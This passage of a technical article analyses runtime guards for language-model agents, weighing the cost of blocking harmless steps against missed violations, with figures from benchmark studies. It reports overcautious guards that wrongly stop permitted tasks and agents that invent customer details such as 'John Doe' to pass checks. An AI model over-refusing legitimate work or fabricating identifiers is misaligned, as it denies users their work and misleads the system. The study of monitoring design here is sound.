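Mistaken stops do more damage when most tasks are harmless. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) reports that an agent completed 61.9% of safe tasks without a guard, but only 45.2% with a guard that wrongly flagged 26.8% of them. Giving the same guard a camera image cut its false alarms to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but weakened its response to real attacks.

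A guard can also interrupt harmless work because its policy is too restrictive. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that exactly enforced a policy letting agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely required changing records, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

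An early block can also look arbitrary, because the blocked step is often harmless in itself. An employee who sees the agent blocked from opening a file it has permission to read may conclude that the enforcer is broken, and sometimes the employee will be right. Of the 307 false alarms that *StepGuard* (2026) analyses, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools, and another 25.7% involved something suspicious that the agent had handled safely.

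### The cost rule

Three quantities determine whether a block is worthwhile:

- p is the chance that the run will end in a violation if the proposed action goes ahead.
- L is the harm saved by stopping now instead of at the breach.
- C is the cost of stopping a run that would have ended well.

Blocking costs (1 − p)C on average, because it does damage only if the run would have complied. Allowing the action costs pL. Blocking is therefore cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, or

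p > C/(L + C).

If L = 9C, the enforcer should block when the chance of a violation is above 10%, which corresponds to a safety threshold of 0.9. If L = C, the safety threshold is 0.5. *PRISM* (2026) derives a similar rule for assistants that decide whether to offer help unasked.

After opening a case, the bank's agent complies in 78 of 100 sessions and breaks the policy in the other 22. If C is the loss from stopping a session that would have complied, and L is the loss from a violation, then stopping all 100 sessions loses 78C and letting them run loses 22L. When L = 9C, letting them run loses 198C, so the bank should stop them. When L = 3C, letting them run loses only 66C, so the bank should allow the agent to open cases.

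L measures what an early block saves compared with a block at the last moment, not the full harm of a violation. If a last-moment block would prevent all the damage, blocking earlier saves only the work done in between. For the robot with a fork in the microwave, L is small if the enforcer can still stop it from switching the microwave on.

When a violation is certain, p = 1 and the cost of blocking, (1 − p)C, is zero, so the enforcer should block whenever doing so prevents any harm. An exact search gives this certainty if the policy and the model are correct.

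### When stepping in doesn't help

The cost rule assumes that a block prevents the harm. Many systems instead ask the agent to try again, which can fail or can spoil a run that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, call the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues the recovery rate, r, and the share of successful runs that it ruins the disruption rate, d. If a rescued task matters as much as a ruined one, stepping in helps when

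p > d/(r + d).

One monitor was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But on question-answering tasks, it cut one model's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%. In a pilot on household tasks, interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and ruined about 56% of successful ones, so they would help only if more than 82% of runs would otherwise fail. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose slightly, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

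Multiplying L by r and C by d combines the two rules. With L = 9C and the household rates, the enforcer should step in when p is above 0.34 rather than 0.1. Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring these rates on about 50 tasks before deployment.

Stepping in does not always help when the risk of failure is high. In the bank's trap state, a violation is certain, but blocking another file read would prevent nothing. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from the same point with different actions to measure how much each intervention helped, then trained a predictor to estimate that benefit instead of the risk of failure. On household tasks, the average loss from choosing the wrong response fell from 0.51 to 0.09, but the gains on two reasoning benchmarks were small.

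Stopping can also do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that had to reset and start again after each stop. It assumed that one reset was equivalent to running ten typical successful attempts. In one setting, 14% of attempts failed, all by running out of time. By the paper's figures, stopping a failing attempt immediately would save the equivalent of about 0.23 resets, while stopping a good one would waste about 1.24. Even a detector that recognised every failure at once would do more harm than good if it also stopped more than about 3% of good attempts. For a real monitor that watched for lack of progress, the limit was 1%, and it stopped 7%.

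### How small error rates add up

A false-alarm rate that looks low for a single step can be high for a whole task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps and its errors are independent, it interrupts about 39% of harmless 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To interrupt no more than 5% of them, it could wrongly block only about one harmless step in 1,000. Real errors often cluster in the same tasks, so the guard may interrupt fewer tasks but some of them repeatedly.

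Developers should measure false alarms per task. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test on the AgentDojo benchmark in which general monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) sets a threshold for the whole run. It takes runs that ended well, records the highest risk score each reached at any step, and places the threshold near the top of those scores. To be 95% confident of stopping at most 5% of good runs, a developer needs at least 59 good runs to calibrate the threshold. With exactly 59, the threshold is the highest score among them. The guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the calibration runs.

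False alarms can outnumber correct blocks when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed actions lead to a violation, and a guard catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It makes 9 correct blocks and about 50 wrong ones, so about 15% of its blocks are correct.

This guard may still be worth using. If L = 9C, its correct blocks save 81C and its wrong ones cost about 50C. If L = 5C, the correct blocks save only 45C, so the bank would be better off without the guard. Even when the guard saves more than it costs, people may stop taking its refusals seriously if they find that five in six are mistaken.

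### Which step to block

If the policy and model are exact, the step to block is the one that enters a dead state. A session that starts in a live state and ends in a violation has exactly one such step, because no path leads from a dead state back to a live one.

Blocking sooner removes compliant options. If the enforcer never let the bank's agent open a case, it would prevent the trap but also every properly reported complaint. If it blocks later, the agent is already in the trap. When an event that nobody can block leads into the dead state, the enforcer has to block an earlier action and accept that this also rules out some compliant behavior.

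The last moment at which stepping in would help is harder to find without an exact model. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues looked for it by restoring failed robot runs to saved points and trying again from each. In one setting, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which carrying on would probably have worked. When they also tried a scripted recovery move, the number rose to 34. The last useful moment therefore depends on what the robot can do next, just as a new way to comply can turn a dead state into a live one. In the runs where they could compare the alarm with the last useful moment for a robot that carried on, every monitor gave its alarm too late more than half the time.

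### Acting now or waiting

When p is uncertain, the enforcer can sometimes learn more before deciding. Suppose the bank's agent wants to draft a reply to a customer, and there is a 30% chance that the reply will reveal another customer's details. With L = 9C, the cost rule favours blocking the draft. But the enforcer could let the agent write it and then scan it before the agent sends it. Suppose the scan catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 5% of clean drafts:

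| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Block the drafting | 0.70C |
| Allow drafting, then scan before sending | 0.31C, plus the cost of the scan |
| Allow drafting and sending without a scan | 2.70C |

Waiting is best if the scan costs less than about 0.4C. Waiting works because the agent can delete the draft before anyone sees it. If the agent's tool writes and sends the reply in a single call, there is no draft to scan, and the enforcer should block the call.

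The enforcer can usually wait to block a reversible step if it will get another chance before any lasting harm occurs. For an irreversible step, it has to apply the cost rule immediately. Some steps are only partly reversible. For example, an agent can delete a calendar entry, but it can't make other people forget the invitation.

*Learn then Bet* shows how an enforcer can gather evidence over several steps. Its monitor keeps a running score that rises with each warning sign and falls at each step without one. Suppose the score starts at 1, each warning multiplies it by 1.67, each step without one multiplies it by 0.83, and the monitor stops the run at 20. Stopping the run would then take at least six steps, with a warning at every one. A coding agent wouldn't be stopped for one odd step, but this method would be far too slow to stop a bank transfer.

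*When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) balances the accuracy of an alert against a penalty for each step of delay. A per-step penalty suits wasted computation, which builds up gradually. With a money transfer, waiting does almost no harm until the money leaves, when the full amount may be lost.

An enforcer can also use extra resources to get more information before deciding whether to block. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), for example, a gate can run a check before an agent acts on something it remembers. A gate that declined every action would avoid harm and need no checks, so the paper also measures how many safe actions the gate lets through.

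### Checks that raised task success

Blocking can help an agent finish its task if the blocked action would have caused damage the agent couldn't repair. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested this on simulated airline bookings. The airline's tools carried out some requests that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify for cancellation, and returned no error. In 78% of failed runs, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported a problem.

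Reddy and colleagues added four checks that read the database before each change and rejected calls that broke specific rules. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The stronger GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers didn't repeat that test. The share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed on all five attempts also rose, from 8% to 26%.

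Some of the checks were much more accurate than others. This table covers the four checks and a fifth that Reddy and colleagues left out of the final set:

| What the check covered | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record before reading it | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage | 2 | 40 |
| Basic-economy tickets (left out) | 15 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

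The baggage check always gave the same answer in the same situation, but only 2 of its 42 blocks were correct. By the cost rule, it is worthwhile only if L is more than 20 times C. Reddy and colleagues removed each of the five checks in turn, and success fell only when they removed the cancellation check.

In a retail test, where the tools already rejected many forbidden requests, similar checks didn't help. The airline results support blocking irreversible mistakes, but they don't show whether looking ahead for traps helps, because each check judged only the proposed call. Reddy and colleagues also tested the checks on the same set of tasks throughout. Part of the gain may have come from the explanations given with each rejection.

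A correct block doesn't always lead to a completed task. On one airline task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and concluded that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure safe task completion. They rated the certainty of this evidence "very low" because it comes from a single study.

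In that study, *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the calls of airline and retail agents built on two small open models. The checker caught up to 94% of forbidden calls. Even so, in every setting the agents completed only about 5% of tasks or fewer without a violation:

| Agent and tasks | Safe completions without a checker | Safe completions with a policy checker |
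|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The table doesn't show that enforcement reduces safe completion, though Dantas and colleagues list this result as evidence that it does. The agents almost never completed tasks safely without the checker, and they did the same or slightly better with it. The study shows that a checker can catch most forbidden calls and still leave nearly all tasks unfinished or completed unsafely.

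Many violations involved invented customer details. When one customer hesitated to share personal information, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. Sah and colleagues propose a fixed check, similar to the airline checks, that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result.

After nearly 85% of interventions, the agents also failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated themselves or stalled. Planning and checking together used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

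Dantas and colleagues recommend that an enforcer help the agent find a compliant alternative when it blocks an action. They also suggest combining early warnings with hard blocks for violations that are severe and nearly certain. The cost rule supports this, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken stop and is therefore justified at a lower risk. ProbGuard's household tests fit this pattern, since re-prompting the agent reduced the number of completed runs far less than halting it did.

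### What a useful refusal contains

For a trap, a useful refusal names the rules in conflict and gives a continuation that still complies. The bank's enforcer could tell the agent:

> You can't read this file until you've sent the report on the open case. Rule A requires the report before the session ends, and Rule B forbids sending it after you read the file.

To find the rules in conflict, the enforcer can start with the whole policy, remove one rule, and search again for a compliant completion of the blocked prefix. If there is still none, it leaves that rule out for good. If there is one, it puts the rule back. After it has tried every rule, those that remain are a conflicting set of the kind Maggi and colleagues describe. The enforcer needs to tell the agent about only these rules, which might be two of a bank's 20.

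To find a continuation, the enforcer can search from the state before the blocked action, preferably for a path that still includes that action later. It should suggest only steps that the agent can take. In Zhao and colleagues' simulation, the agent was advised to switch off the power strip, which it could not do. If the only compliant option is to stop, the enforcer should state this in the refusal so that the agent can hand the task to a person.

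Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. With the explanation, agents made 719 blocked calls instead of 983. They also met the missing requirement and completed the action in 9.1% of cases instead of 5.5%. Task success rose for four of the five models, but the overall rise from 68.9% to 70.9% could be due to chance.

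In another test, a program searched by itself for permitted alternatives to 252 calls that the enforcer had refused because of a wrong value. It found one for 88 of them, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The program ran only after the sessions had ended, so the test doesn't show whether agents would have used its corrections.

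In all of these refusals, the blocked call itself broke a rule. Blocking a trap is harder to explain, because the action breaks no rule itself and a list of broken rules would be empty. Agents may also have more trouble recovering, since they have to reorder several steps instead of correcting one call.

If the enforcer blocks an action because of an estimate, there may be no conflict between rules to report. It can instead name the rule at risk, give the estimated chance of a violation, and suggest a way to lower that chance. It should also label the figure as an estimate, so that someone who knows more about the task can overrule the block.
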